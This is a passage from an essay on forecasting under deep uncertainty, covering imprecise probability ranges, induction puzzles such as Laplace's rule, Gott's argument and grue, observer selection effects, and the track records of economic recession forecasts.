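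The philosopher James M. Joyce mentioned, but did not endorse, a repair along the lines of dismissing the members who start out almost certain. Vallinder proved that it fails. If every member has to start between 10 and 90 per cent, the range after ten heads runs from 10 to 100 per cent, which is wider than before. Some members who began just above 10 per cent have hardly moved because they respond so little to evidence, while those who respond most are now almost certain of heads.

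Limiting how stubborn starting opinions can be allows the range to narrow as evidence comes in. The statistician Peter Walley proposed this in a 1991 book, and Bradley uses it to defend ranges against the charge of inertia. If no starting opinion may count for more than *s* tosses, the range after *k* heads in *n* tosses runs from *k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*). With *s* = 2, the range is 0 to 100 per cent before the first toss, about 83 to 100 per cent after ten heads in ten tosses, and 49.9 to 50.1 per cent after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. But the limit is a choice, and it matters when there is little evidence. With *s* = 20, ten heads in ten tosses leave a range of about 33 to 100 per cent. Bradley thinks the choice can depend on how cautious a person is, and that rational people need not all make the same one.

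### What it takes to learn

Someone who uses Walley's set starts with a range from 0 to 1 for the probability of heads and still learns from the tosses. She doesn't know the coin's bias, but she isn't totally ignorant, because she makes assumptions about how tosses bear on it. She assumes that their order is irrelevant and that each head is a reason to expect more heads, and she limits how stubborn any committee member can be. A totally ignorant person could not exclude even a committee member who, on seeing heads, becomes nearly certain that the next toss will be tails.

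Gong and Meng prove a more general theorem. Suppose a person's range for some claim is 0 to 1, and that every member of her committee gives the evidence at least some fixed probability above zero. Then her range for the claim will still be 0 to 1 after she learns the evidence, however strong it is. The reason is simple. One member is certain that the claim is false and another is certain that it is true. Both thought the evidence possible, so neither has to change their mind. (The coin falls outside this theorem, because some members give a run of heads a probability as close to zero as anyone likes. There it is stubbornness that causes the inertia.)

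The theorem covers the usual method, in which each member revises separately, and one alternative, the Geometric rule. Another method, Dempster's rule, can narrow a range that runs from 0 to 1. In Gong and Meng's example, a champion boxer fights a champion wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. We know nothing about the fight, but a witness reports that the results matched, so either the boxer won and the coin landed heads or the wrestler won and it landed tails. If each member revises separately, the boxer's chance of having won stays between 0 and 1. Dempster's rule makes it exactly 1/2. That is sensible if the witness means that the coin decided the fight, but not if she only noticed a coincidence. In other problems, the rule leads people to accept bets that together are certain to lose. None of the three methods both avoids such losses and lets people learn from complete ignorance.

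Statisticians do learn about quantities of which they claim complete ignorance. Martin reviews methods that start with a probability anywhere "between 0 and 1", don't use Bayes's theorem, and still come with guarantees about how often they will mislead. But the basic versions assume a statistical model, which gives the probability of the data for each value of the unknown quantity. That is a modest assumption for a coin, but nobody has such a model for a break unlike anything in the record.

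Anyone who can learn from evidence did not start from total ignorance. Someone might say that nobody can say anything about whether growth will break by 2050, but that five years of accelerating output would make her think a break likely. She already has a view about what tends to come before a break, so she is unsure rather than totally ignorant. Cowen's agnosticism was not total ignorance either, because he called extinction a distant possibility, which rules out high probabilities.

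### One price or two

The best-known argument for giving every claim a single number concerns bets. The philosopher Frank Ramsey came close to it in 1926, and in 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the version that most later writers use. On this account, a person's credence that growth will break by 2050 is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it does. Suppose her price is 40p, and she would also buy or sell for 40p a ticket that pays £1 if growth does *not* break by then. Someone can then buy both tickets from her for 80p, and she will owe him £1 whatever happens. If both her prices were 60p, he could sell her the tickets for £1.20, and she would get back only £1. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if all her prices obey the rules of probability, which require these two to add up to £1.

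The argument assumes that she must buy and sell at the same price. Bradley drops that assumption, as Walley did. A currency dealer buys euros for less than she sells them for, and nobody thinks she is irrational. Someone with a range of 5 to 80 per cent would buy the ticket on a break for less than 5p and sell it for more than 80p. For the ticket on no break, her limits are 20p and 95p. She does not trade at prices in between. She would pay less than 25p for the pair and charge more than 175p for it, so nobody can trap her into a loss. The totally ignorant person pays nothing for either ticket and won't sell one for less than £1.

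Betting therefore gives no reason to think that total ignorance is incoherent. But a totally ignorant bettor is safe only because she refuses nearly every bet, and people can't always refuse. Knight's manufacturer has to expand his factory or leave it as it is. A critic could say that if he expands, he reveals that he thinks success is likely enough, even if he claims to have no opinion.

Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that we cannot tell whether a choice reveals what someone wants without knowing more about his state of mind. The same goes for what he believes. A person who has to pick one of two unmarked doors will pick one. If pressed for a best guess about his sales, the manufacturer might say 55 per cent without thinking that his evidence favours 55 over 45. Some decision rules use the whole range of probabilities instead of a best guess. This answers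 the critic who replies that the guess must decide any forced choice between two options, so it makes no practical difference whether the manufacturer calls it a belief.

The critic also can't simply say that people with exact credences make better decisions. If "better" means a higher expected gain, the critic needs probabilities to calculate it, and the two sides disagree about whether there are any exact ones to use. Past results would be fairer evidence, but they come from questions that already have answers.

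### How ignorant the evidence requires anyone to be

As Vallinder presents it, Joyce argues for ranges because evidence is rarely rich enough to justify an exact probability. A person who assigns 0.5 to the half-and-half urn is reflecting what she knows, but if she assigns 0.5 to the urn of unknown colours, she is acting as if she had information that she lacks. Joyce concludes that she should keep every probability function compatible with her evidence. He accepts that this sometimes makes learning impossible. "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance," he writes about the coin, because to learn from data a person must already have views about how the data should change her mind.

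Vallinder objects that the problem goes far beyond odd coins. Before a person has any evidence, almost every probability function is compatible with it. She can reasonably insist that if the chance of rain is 30 per cent, her credence in rain should be 0.3, but that rule doesn't settle how likely it is that the chance is 30 per cent. By Joyce's standard, she starts with a range from 0 to 1 for every claim that logic leaves open, and she keeps it until her evidence proves or refutes the claim. Vallinder's friend Jakob loves spicy food, and the two have eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, together a few times in the past year. Joyce's standard appears to allow both a credence of 0.001 that Jakob will have phaal tonight, which is clearly too low, and a credence of 0.9, which is clearly too high.

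Joyce could avoid this by restricting the set, but a restriction such as Walley's limit on stubbornness does not come from the evidence, and he objected to exact numbers on the grounds that they go beyond the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* raises a similar difficulty for the philosopher Susanna Rinard, who argues that nobody should have a range from 0 to 1. If the widest permissible range stops just short of both ends, the evidence does not determine how far short.

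Vallinder thinks that defenders of ranges should probably concede that people's starting points are largely up to them, which would make ranges permissible but not compulsory. Alternatively, they could give the members of the committee different weights. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a person's range might still be 0 to 100 per cent, but she could place far more confidence in the members between 48 and 52 per cent than in those above 60. He is less hopeful about removing members that gave the evidence a very low probability, because the result could depend on the order in which the evidence arrived, and the committee could end up empty.

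Vallinder's objection is convincing against the view that evidence alone should fix the range of credences. It doesn't refute the more modest view that general principles also narrow the range. A preference for simple explanations, for example, justifies a low credence that the sun will stop rising tomorrow, without fixing an exact figure. But someone who rejects 55 per cent as arbitrary still has to explain why her own range stops at 80 and not at 81. If she answers that her principles feel right, someone else could defend a best guess about 2050 in the same way.

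Even so, a range commits her to less than a single number does. If her credence in a break is 0.55, she has to consider it more likely than heads on a fair coin and less likely than drawing a red marble from an urn in which 56 of 100 are red. If she has a range instead and its top moves from 80 to 81 percent, she withdraws judgement on only a few comparisons near that edge.

The table compares the three answers to the question about world growth, assuming that the person who declined to answer meant a range from 0 to 1. She may have meant only that she had not thought about it.

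| | Exactly 50 per cent | 5 to 80 per cent | Total ignorance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a ticket that pays £1 if growth breaks by 2050 | Buys below 50p, sells above 50p | Buys below 5p, sells above 80p, otherwise does not trade | Pays nothing for it, never sells for less than £1 |
| Compares a break with heads on a fair coin | Equally likely | No verdict | No verdict |
| Compares a break with drawing one marked ticket from a hundred | A break is likelier | A break is likelier | No verdict |
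| Compares a break by 2050 with a break by 2040 | 2050 at least as likely | 2050 at least as likely | 2050 at least as likely |
| Learns from evidence that neither proves nor refutes a break | Moves to another exact figure, or stays at 50 if the evidence is irrelevant | Can shift, narrow or widen the range, or stay stuck if the set includes very stubborn members | Stays at 0 to 1 |

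## Does a long unbroken record justify expecting more of the same?

People without a model usually still have a record of the past. Suppose a dynasty has ruled a country for 100 years, and an outsider who knows nothing else about the place has to judge whether the dynasty will fall. She might argue that it has survived every year, so it will probably go on surviving. She is giving an argument for the continuity default, so she claims more than the investors Keynes described, who followed it out of habit.

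In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, that nobody can justify expecting a past pattern to continue without assuming the conclusion. Logic alone can't justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and trees flourish in December. Experience can't either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, a significant number of philosophers have accepted that the problem is insoluble. Hume still thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Someone who predicts radical change faces the same problem, since she also has to reason from experience.

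In *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell gives the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell argues that we can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past by pointing out that it always has, because that is experience of "past futures" and the question is about "future futures". Each meal gives the chicken another reason to expect the next one, but also brings it closer to the weight at which the farmer will kill it. The farmer's plan never changes, but the chicken has only a perfect record of its meals and does not know why it is being fed.

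### A hundred years without a break

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how strongly a long unbroken record supports expecting more of the same. In his most famous example, quoted in the blog post *The sun always rises* (2009), he took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and set the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that the chance of a break is the same every year, that nobody knows this chance, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. We can derive the rule without calculus by throwing balls at random onto a line one metre long. The distance in metres from the first ball to the right-hand end is the unknown chance that a dynasty falls in any given year. Each later ball is one year. The dynasty falls that year if the ball lands to the right of the first one, and otherwise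 survives.

After 100 unbroken years there are 101 balls on the line, and the first is the furthest to the right. Nothing distinguishes one throw from another, so the next ball is equally likely to take any of the 102 places in the order. Only one of those places is to the right of the first ball. The chance that the dynasty falls next year is therefore 1/102, or just under 1 per cent. After *n* unbroken years it is 1/(*n* + 2).

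A dynasty that has lasted one century will last another if the first ball is still furthest to the right when there are 201 balls. The first ball has a 1/201 chance of being furthest to the right among 201 balls, and a 1/101 chance among 101. Dividing 1/201 by 1/101 gives the dynasty a 101/201 chance of lasting another century, so the chance that it falls at some point in the next 100 years is 100/201, or about half. Even on Laplace's assumptions, then, a century of stability justifies expecting the next year to be stable but not the whole next century.

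Those assumptions are less neutral than they look. If the outsider spreads her belief evenly over the yearly chance of a break, she starts out giving the dynasty only a 1/101 chance of lasting 100 years. If she spreads it evenly over the chance per century instead, she starts with even odds that the dynasty will survive the first century, and once it has, she puts the chance of a break in the second at 1/3. Like the forecaster with the doubling times, she gets a different answer when she describes the same ignorance in different units.

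The answer changes much more if she allows that a break may be impossible. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that some law rules it out, and otherwise reasons year by year as Laplace did. A century without a break is certain if the law holds and has a 1/101 chance if it does not. After that century, her credence in the law is 101/102, and the chance of a break in the next 100 years is only about 0.5 per cent. This reasoning is sensible for sunrise but silly for a dynasty. All three calculations use the same record of a hundred unbroken years, so the difference between answers of 1/2, 1/3 and 0.5 per cent comes entirely from what she believed beforehand.

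Laplace's rule also assumes that the yearly chance stays fixed. If a revolutionary movement appeared last winter, the earlier years reflect a chance that may no longer apply.

### Gott's argument from age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same figures from a different assumption. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's lifetime and had a 50 per cent chance of coming in the middle half. If he was there at the start of the middle half, the Wall would last for another three times its current age, and if he was there at the end, for another third of its age. Gott later recalled telling a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

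*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993, in *Nature*) estimates how much longer a thing will last from its present age. It assumes only that the observer has turned up at a random moment in the thing's life, not that the yearly chance of its ending is fixed. The probability that the thing will last at least another *Y* times its present age is then 1/(1 + *Y*). This gives even odds that it will last at least as long again, and a 95 per cent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For a dynasty that has ruled for 100 years, that range is about two and a half to 3,900 years. The dynasty's chance of falling is 1/101 in the next year and 1/2 in the next century.

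In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves objected that Gott's rule cannot be universal. He imagined someone who knocks at the wrong house and finds a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday. The rule gives her a 1 in 2 chance of living past 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150. Caves argued that the rule goes wrong in moving from not knowing a thing's age to knowing it. If we know only that something is in progress, it is just as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. Once we learn its age, we should use our earlier beliefs about how long such things last and exclude any lifetime shorter than that age.

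In December 1999 Caves also offered Gott a bet on each of six dogs, the ones over ten years old on a list of 24 belonging to people in his department. He would bet $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that Caves later checked with the owners and all six dogs had died.

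Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his rule should work for the whole group. He had tested it on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. The outcome was known for 312 of them, and the 95 per cent range had been right for 295, or 94.6 per cent. Caves would also have predicted this close match, because any large group chosen without regard to age should give roughly this result, just as about half the dogs will be in the first half of their lives. The test therefore does not show that the rule works for one dynasty whose age we know.

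Gott and Caves agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Gott accepts that data on similar cases can give a narrower range. When Bill Clinton had been in office for 127 days, Gott's rule predicted that he would stay between 3 and 4,953 more. Constitutional limits and the history of earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 more days, and Clinton left office after 2,795. Caves concedes that Gott's rule is the best bet for someone who can't identify any time scale, such as a human lifespan or the length of a career.

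Such a person would also have to come upon the question at a random moment, and people seldom do. Gott says he would not use his rule at a wedding, because guests come to see a marriage begin. An outsider who asks about the dynasty because crowds have filled the capital hasn't come at a random moment either, and neither has Knight's manufacturer, who asks about his sales only because he has a new rival.

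### One record, several continuations

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a record does not determine what "more of the same" would be. He invented the word *grue*. With 2050 as the cutoff, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be green, and the second that it will be blue. After 100 emeralds, Laplace's rule gives a 101/102 chance that this one will be green. If we count grue emeralds instead, the rule gives the same chance that it will be blue.

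"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green after it. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to explain what we mean by "green". His solution was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions. This fairly describes what people do, but it relies on another past record, and nobody has a long record of successful predictions about conditions that have never occurred. The same difficulty arises without invented words. For example, the manufacturer's customer numbers allowed three different forecasts of "no change".

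John Norton concluded in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that no universal rule justifies projecting a record beyond the observed cases. Only facts about the particular subject can justify it. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of one element generally share their physical properties. An inference of the same form fails for wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

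Earlier writers also noticed that predictions should take account of knowledge beyond the record itself. Russell observed that someone who has seen only white swans may think it probable that all swans are white, but should be more careful if they know how much colour varies within other species. Laplace, just after giving his odds on sunrise, added that they are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Caves's time scales are another example of such knowledge.

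Critics object that people learned the facts about elements by induction, so the justification never ends. Norton replies that each projection depends on other particular facts, not on a general principle that has to support itself. Philosophers dispute whether this answers Hume, but Norton's theory is better practical advice than counting years. The outsider should ask what has kept the dynasty in power (a loyal army, perhaps, or an undisputed heir) and whether it is still in place. If she has no idea, the theory gives her no grounds to predict either the dynasty's survival or its fall. Few people know so little, since even a count of how often dynasties have fallen elsewhere is a fact about the subject.

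### Records that only survivors can keep

Suppose the outsider learned of the hundred unbroken years from the palace archive. Dynasties that fell in their first decade have no palace archive. If she visits only reigning families, she will find an unbroken record every time, however often dynasties fall.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this point to disasters that could wipe out humanity. People can find in their past only events that left someone alive to look. Suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life, and each has a 50 per cent chance of a certain catastrophe over some long period. The catastrophe leaves survivors one time in ten. At the end of the period, 500 planets have had no catastrophe and another 50 have survived one. Only about 9 per cent of those 550 planets have a catastrophe in their history, though the true rate was 50 per cent. If the catastrophe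 always killed everyone, none of the planets that still had intelligent life would have one in their history.

It is less clear whether a clean history gives survivors any evidence about the risk of fatal disasters. One view is that it doesn't, because they could not have seen any other kind of history. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad counts against this. If dozens of marksmen all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed any other outcome. Similarly, survivors might reason that clean histories are more common on safe planets than on dangerous ones, so theirs is some evidence of safety. On either view, they can't treat the frequency of past disasters as a direct measure of the danger. This problem is confined to breaks that destroy observers or their records. A collapse in economic growth, for example,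 would leave economists alive to record it.

### Rules that are almost always right

The best argument for assuming continuity by default is practical. Someone who expects little to change avoids a great many mistakes with almost no downside. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker grants most of this argument before he attacks it. He accepts that most predicted catastrophes never happen and that most excited claims about new things are wrong. He also cites the sociologist Peter Rossi, who spent decades evaluating social programmes and concluded that the expected net effect of any large one is about zero.

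But part of this success comes from how often we ask the question. If a dynasty falls after 100 years, a courtier who said every morning that it would not fall that day will have been wrong only once, and right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Yet he could not have used his rule to predict when the dynasty would fall.

*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people like this courtier. A security guard hears noises at night, and each time he checks, it is the wind. He stops checking and is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a rock painted with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" would be right just as often. He gives the same answer whether or not there is a robber, so his answer is no evidence of whether there is one.

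Alexander also describes an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly follow a rule that the volcano is not erupting. The queen promotes whoever turns out to be right, and after 500 years only the rule-followers are left. This is plausible because such a volcano has about a 61 per cent chance of staying quiet for 500 years. A listener who was already 99.9 per cent sure that the volcano would stay quiet might then hear the advisers all agree and become 99.999 per cent sure, even though they have only repeated the rule she started with.

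Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replied that the rock is useful to a guard who would otherwise suspect a robbery at every gust of wind, provided that he ignores it when he hears something smash. He also doubted that a forecaster who always bets on "nothing ever changes" would come out ahead if someone kept score, because surprising things do happen and each would ruin his results. Whether they would depends on how the scorer treats certainty. Suppose one change occurs in 1,000 questions. Under a rule that adds up the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, a forecaster who always says 0 per cent gets a penalty of 1, and one who always says 0.1 per cent gets 0.999. Under a logarithmic rule, the first forecaster's penalty is infinite. Mowshowitz's other objection, that it is often unclear what "nothing changes" predicts, is harder to answer. For one country, it might mean that democracy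 survives, but for the world, it might mean that democracies keep collapsing about as often as before.

Counting correct answers can also favour the less useful adviser. Suppose that the volcano erupts once in 1,000 years, and an honest adviser raises the alarm in ten of those years, including the right one. With nine false alarms, she is right 99.1 per cent of the time, while an adviser who never raises the alarm is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But when she raises the alarm, the chance of an eruption that year is 1 in 10, compared with an average of 1 in 1,000 across all years.

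## How economic and energy forecasters fare when conditions shift

Economic forecasters are in much the same position as the advisers on the volcanic island, except that recessions are common enough to give them a track record. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, giving 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12 per cent. Economies usually recover from recessions, so a recession need not be a break. The record shows how well economists foresee interruptions to growth, which they have seen many times before.

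The table gives the results for private economists, using the average forecast from a monthly survey.

| Date of the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth in recession years | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 5.85 percentage points | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 4.82 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 2.01 | 27 |
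| October of the year itself | 118 | 0.41 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund did no better than private economists, predicting 6 of the 153 recessions in April of the year before. The private economists were right in 1,150 cases, while always predicting growth would have been right in 1,153. Their few early warnings were still informative, because a recession followed 5 of the 13, or 38 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of all years.

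Part of the failure comes from how the study scores forecasts. Suppose an economist sees a 25 per cent chance that output will fall by 3 per cent and a 75 per cent chance that it will grow by 3 per cent. Her average forecast is growth of 1.5 per cent, so if the recession comes, the study counts her as having missed it, even though she thought it twice as likely as usual. But if economists had suspected recessions in this way, their forecasts for recession years would have been lower than their forecasts for other years. In April of the year before a recession, there was almost no difference. The forecasts began to differ only around the middle of that year, and economists then cut them repeatedly, each time by too little.

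An and colleagues consider two explanations. Forecasters may lack the information to predict a recession, or they may have little incentive to predict one, because being wrong could damage their reputation more than being right would help it. Forecasters also miss booms, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues take this as some support for the first explanation, since economic models may be unable to produce large swings in either direction.

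Recessions remained hard to predict after the financial crisis of 2008. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by late in the year before each one. By September 2009 they were predicting recessions in eight countries for 2010, and they were right about three.

### The recession that did not come

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake. In October 2022 a Bloomberg Economics model put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 100 per cent, up from 65 per cent in its previous update. The model used 13 economic and financial indicators, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Forecast for U.S. Recession Within Year Hits 100%*. It put the chance of a recession at 25 per cent within ten months and 73 per cent within eleven. Together, the three figures imply a 75 per cent chance that the recession would begin in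 the eleventh or twelfth month, which is very precise timing given that economists seldom predict recessions at all.

The United States avoided a recession from 2023 through 2025, according to Brookings' *Making sense of labor market indicators amid data imperfections*. The model was therefore overconfident, because it had put the chance of a recession at 100 per cent. A separate survey of 42 economists in October 2022 had put the chance at 60 per cent. That left a 40 per cent chance of no recession, so this outcome alone can't show that the survey's estimate was too high.

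A second model's failure is more instructive because the model had first passed a demanding test. The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* (2025) uses the Beige Book, a collection of reports on local business conditions that the US Federal Reserve publishes eight times a year. Researchers used software to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They fitted the model to data up to 1984, used it to estimate the chance of a recession at the next report, then added that report to the data and repeated the process. The results were very reliable from the mid-1980s until the pandemic recession of 2020, and the only false alarms came just before or after real recessions.

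The same model then gave three clear false alarms, in November 2022, the autumn of 2023 and April 2025. New tariffs were an obvious cause of the last, but the researchers trace the first two to a change in what drives business sentiment. Before 2021, sentiment rose with economic growth and fell with inflation. Afterwards, neither had a statistically significant effect, and sentiment seemed to respond much more to interest rates. More than thirty years of successful out-of-sample forecasts did not ensure that the model would keep working, because the link between sentiment and growth had held throughout those years and then weakened.

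### Seeing the present

Economists often don't know that a recession has begun. *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026) reports that the committee that dates US recessions has taken about seven months on average to announce that one has started. Early output figures can also be badly wrong. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries* (Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, 2025) tested five statistical methods on 20 countries. Revised figures showed that output fell in the first quarter of 2008 in seven more countries than the figures available that June had indicated. Using the revised figures for forecasts made in June would have raised the estimated chance of recession in those seven countries by 15 to 30 percentage points. All five methods did much better over the first four quarters ahead than over the four after that.

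Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues tested whether measures of opinion can make up for delays in economic statistics. Using only the data available at each date, they compared a model based on "hard" data, such as output, employment and share prices, with one based on "soft" data, such as consumer surveys and the tone of the news. The soft-data model gave more warnings ahead of real downturns, including in late 2007, but also more false alarms. Combining the two often helped, because a fall in sentiment is more worrying when the hard data are also weakening. The approach is useful for the year ahead, but the data start in August 1999, and only three US recessions have begun since then, one of them caused by a pandemic.

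Another recent approach detects recessions instead of predicting them. The search in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) found 137,457 rules that would have picked out all 12 US recessions between 1947 and 2021 without a false alarm. With so many rules fitting the same 12 events, a perfect fit is weak evidence that any particular rule will work next time. The combination the study selected signals a recession about three months after it starts.

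### Three kinds of unpredictability

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, the economists David Hendry and Grayham Mizon explain such failures by separating three reasons why an outcome can be hard to predict. The first, intrinsic unpredictability, is ordinary random variation in a known distribution. The second, instance unpredictability, comes from rare extreme results. A forecaster may know that these will occur from time to time, but not when or how large they will be. The third, extrinsic unpredictability, comes from unforeseen shifts in the distribution itself.

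They illustrate all three with dice in an article for the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University. With a fair die, three sixes in a row should come up about once in 216 attempts. Ten in a row has a one in 60 million chance, but would probably happen somewhere if a billion people played every day. If a cheat hides a magnet that makes sixes more likely on his turns, the other players' calculations, which are correct for a fair die, no longer apply.

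Only the third kind involves a break, though its first result may look just like a rare extreme. Later results help to tell the two apart. In any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation, the chance of a result ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100. If results are independent, the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000, so a run of them is good evidence that the distribution has changed. The bankers who reported moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row were probably seeing fairly ordinary days from a new distribution.

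Shifts also explain why forecasters can be wrong in the same direction for months. Many standard models contain a long-run average, and their forecasts move back towards it. Hendry (2017) points out in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* that if the average itself has moved, the forecasts keep moving towards the old one. In the recession after the financial crisis, a common type of model predicted that US output would rise while it was falling sharply.

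Hendry and Mizon blame unforeseen shifts for almost all of the forecasting disasters of that period. That is plausible for 2008, when errors were mostly in the same direction, but not necessarily for all 153 recessions in the earlier count. Some may have been bad years in an economy that worked as it had before. One possible reason forecasts adjust so slowly is that people are reluctant to accept bad news, but Tabor argues in *Fixed Models in a Changing World* that reasonable people will also make systematic errors while learning how a changed economy works.

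Explaining a shift afterwards is much easier than forecasting it. Oil prices, for example, help explain past inflation, but they are at least as hard to predict as inflation. Hendry and Mizon do not think foreseeing shifts is logically impossible. A forecaster would need early information about whatever causes them, such as new laws, technologies or financial products, and would need to know how those causes produce the shift.

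### Why a no-change forecast can win

Someone who can't foresee a shift can still respond quickly to one. Suppose a quantity has averaged 10 for a long time and its average then moves permanently to 15. If we ignore random variation, a forecaster who keeps predicting 10 is wrong by 5 in every period after the shift. A no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, is wrong by 5 only once, because the latest value is 15 from then on.

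The no-change forecast responds quickly to shifts, but random variation makes it less accurate in stable times. Suppose the quantity varies around its average with a variance of 4, and each period's variation is independent of the last. While the average stays the same, a forecaster who knows it makes errors with a variance of 4. The no-change forecast's errors have twice that variance, 4 + 4 = 8, because they include the random variation in both the latest value and the next one.

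Which forecast does better overall depends on how often shifts happen and how long the fixed forecaster takes to notice them. After the move from 10 to 15, the fixed forecast has an expected squared error of 25 + 4 = 29 in each period. The no-change forecast has 25 + 8 = 33 in the first period and 8 in each period after that. If the fixed forecaster takes five periods to notice, the expected squared errors add up to 145 for the fixed forecast and 65 for the no-change forecast. That difference of 80 offsets the no-change forecast's larger error over 20 stable periods, which is 4 more per period. If the random variation had a variance of 25 instead of 4, the no-change forecast would never get ahead, because the shift would be no larger than a typical random movement.

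Both forecasters missed the shift when it happened. The no-change forecast does well because it adapts quickly afterwards, so its good record is no evidence that the next period will resemble this one. It ignores everything except the latest value, which is nearly the opposite of trusting a long unbroken record, as the forecaster who kept predicting 10 did.

Hendry applied this in March 2009, when he was teaching at the Bank of Japan and news came that Japanese exports were 40 per cent lower than a year earlier. His audience asked what his methods would predict for the next month. He had not foreseen the collapse either, but he did not assume that it would reverse, so he proposed another 40 per cent fall on the year. His audience was horrified, because they expected exports to start returning to normal. The fall eventually reached 70 per cent.

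Hendry and Mizon later compared two ways of forecasting Japanese exports, using monthly data from July 2008 to June 2011. One was a conventional model based on past values. The other took the latest annual change in exports and added almost all of the change in that figure since the previous month. Its typical error was about a fifth smaller, although it overshot when exports reversed direction. Hendry and Mizon already knew that exports had collapsed, so the comparison shows that adapting can help after a large shift, but not how often it will.

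### What forecasting competitions found

A fairer test uses series chosen without regard to whether they contain breaks. Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ran large competitions in which different methods forecast the same series. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Makridakis and Taleb, 2009) combined two of these competitions, with 4,004 series in all, mostly from economics, finance and business. The no-change forecast had an average error of 17.9 per cent over forecasts of 1 to 18 periods ahead. Adjusting it for the seasons reduced the error to 16.0 per cent, and using a weighted average of recent values, with most weight on the latest, reduced it to 15.0 per cent.

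The best method in the comparison, with an error of 13.6 per cent, also projected the recent trend but assumed that it would gradually fade. It did considerably better than a similar method that let the trend continue without fading. A more complex statistical method, which fitted a separate model to each series, came second at 14.2 per cent. The claim that simple methods win these competitions therefore doesn't hold for no-change forecasts, which came last of the five. The results also count against assuming that growth will continue at its latest pace, at least for the typical business series.

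None of this shows that the best method could predict a turning point. Makridakis and Taleb say it cannot, and they infer that the more sophisticated technique can't either, because it was less accurate overall. Hendry and Mizon cite an argument that simple methods did well because they adapted after shifts. According to that argument, the organisers could not separate the effects of simplicity and adaptability, because no complex method in the competitions adapted in the same way. Complex methods have done better since. The winner of the fourth competition, in 2018, combined a smoothing method with a neural network.

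### Allowing for breaks in advance

Forecasters can also use past breaks in a series to allow for future ones. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006), Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann estimated how long stable periods in a series had lasted and how much its behaviour changed from one to the next. They then averaged over the possible futures, including those with new breaks. Applied to the interest rate on short-term US government debt, their method produced better out-of-sample forecasts than a range of alternatives.

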